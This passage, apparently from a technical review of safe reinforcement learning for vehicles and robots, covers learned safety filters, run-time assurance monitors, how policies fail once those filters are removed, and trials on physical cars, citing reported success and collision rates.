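where $\beta$ is the largest fraction of a small violation that may remain after one step of that controller. In the simulated test, $\varepsilon$ was 0.083 and $\beta$ was 0.1, which gives 0.18. The researchers used 0.2, so walls 2.6 metres from the centre counted as 2.4 metres away. With $\beta = 0.9$, the same error would require a margin of 1.66 metres. They measured $\varepsilon$ on the training samples and used a statistical argument to extend it to other states, so in practice the bound holds with high probability rather than certainty.

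A third version learns the function by reinforcement learning and needs no safe controller. Its error can grow without limit, so it has no guarantee. However, it found a larger safe set, and He and colleagues used it for their main comparison, which started a simulated vehicle from 141 positions among obstacles. Without a filter, a simple controller that ignored obstacles stayed within all limits in 58% of drives, and a learned policy did so in 71%. With this version as the filter, the rates rose to 100% and 96%. Another filter, which first learned a vehicle model and then a barrier function, reached only 79% with either controller, probably because the errors from the two stages combined.

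Collecting the training data requires breaking the limits. He and colleagues suggest doing this in a simulator, but then the restriction is only as good as the simulator. A network trained only on dry roads has no information about wet ones.

*FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter and a driving policy together. A new PPO agent was then trained behind the finished filter, which was held fixed, and was safe in 99.98% of tests in one environment and 100% in another. The filter is still an approximation, however, and the paper doesn't claim a guarantee for the deployed controller.

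### Driving without the restriction

An engineer may want to remove the check after training because it takes too long to compute or needs information that the finished vehicle won't have. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't hold for the policy alone, because it applied only to the corrected commands.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested each with and without a safety monitor. One task was to balance a pendulum, and the others were to dock a spacecraft under a speed limit that decreases near the target, much like the limit on a car approaching a stationary queue. The table shows success rates for PPO agents trained with a monitor that switched to a backup controller when it predicted danger.

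| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents came to depend on the monitor and others didn't, even across training runs with identical settings. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with a penalty for violations and no monitor were consistently among the best when driving unmonitored. Those agents had entered dangerous states during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

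Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report the most extreme failure in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter prevented every collision. After they removed the filter, robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes. SAC had learned to overvalue dangerous commands because the filter had always corrected them, and the training data contained almost no near-collisions.

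They remedy this by creating the missing states artificially. The program places robots close to an obstacle or to each other, moving towards a collision. It computes what the filter would do, then trains the policy to copy it without executing anything. With this addition, the collision rate for SAC fell from 98.3% to zero. Training only on the commands that the robots executed reduced it to 8%.

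The policies were less reliable in situations unlike those in training. When the researchers used them to control 16 robots instead of three, the versions with artificial states collided in 2% to 13% of episodes, and those without them collided in every episode.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't accumulate. If the policy exceeds the filter's limit on how fast the margin may shrink by at most $\bar\nu$, the margin never falls more than $\bar\nu/\alpha$ below zero, where $\alpha$ sets how strict the filter is. With an error of 0.1 m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, that is 10 centimetres. This bound applies to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with inertia, the bound has an extra term that can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers relied on tests. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors and no filter, every drone reached its goal without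 contact. But unlike a quadrotor, which can accelerate in any direction, a car can't move sideways out of danger.

### Tests on physical vehicles

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on a real track, starting from a random policy. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s, and the agent chose a steering angle ten times a second. A supervisor checked each choice against a precomputed set of safe states, each a position and heading. A program built this set by starting with every state on the track and repeatedly removing those from which no steering angle led to a remaining state, until no such states were left. If the agent's choice would take the car out of the set, a conventional controller steered towards the centre line instead.

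Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, and lasted around ten minutes because the car stopped every 20 steps to update its policy. The car never crashed. The researchers then removed the supervisor, and the car completed laps on the training track and on a second track. Its only reward had been a penalty of 1 for each intervention, so it had learned to drive without needing the supervisor. That may be why it did better than the docking agents. Removing the supervisor is still risky, since agents trained this way completed 95% of their laps on one track in simulation, although conventionally trained agents completed only 70%.

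On the real training track, the agent trained on the real car lapped in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 for one trained in a simulator for 30,000 steps. Evans and colleagues credit training on the real car, but their method was also faster in simulation (31.1 seconds against 32.8), so much of the advantage may come from the reward and the supervisor. Even when the agent trains on the car, the supervisor still needs a model to predict the next state. A simple model may be accurate enough at a constant 2 m/s, but it leaves out how the tyres would slide at racing speeds.

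Kochdumper and colleagues tested their check on the same type of car at up to 0.5 m/s. They trained the agent in simulation without the check. On the real track, the car hit an obstacle without the check, but avoided the obstacle and reached the goal with the check. Each correction took 0.14 seconds on average to compute. They don't report how many times they ran the test, so the result shows that the method can run on a real car but not how often it fails.

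Zhang and colleagues used a full-size electric car, a HongQi EHS3, that received a new steering command every 0.02 seconds. A policy trained offline kept the car within the road boundaries, and further learning during the drive helped it follow its path better. In another test, the car learned while driving and steered around obstacles on its path. The program received the obstacles' positions in advance, so the test didn't cover detection failures. The researchers describe these drives individually and give no collision rate.

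These tests reveal little about wet roads, undetected pedestrians or drivers who break the rules. Evidence from road traffic is even more limited, since the collision figures for verified lane changes, motorway driving and urban junctions all come from simulated or recorded traffic, as do the results on comfort limits and on tyre grip at racing speed. Simulated comparisons can also be unfair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found problems such as easier starting positions for the safe agents. Once they corrected these problems, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

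In the tyre-grip study, the simulator and the restriction also used the same vehicle model, so the results don't show what happens when that model is wrong. A more demanding test would give the simulated car less grip, slower brakes or noisier sensors than the restriction assumes, and record how large the mismatch has to be before the car crashes.
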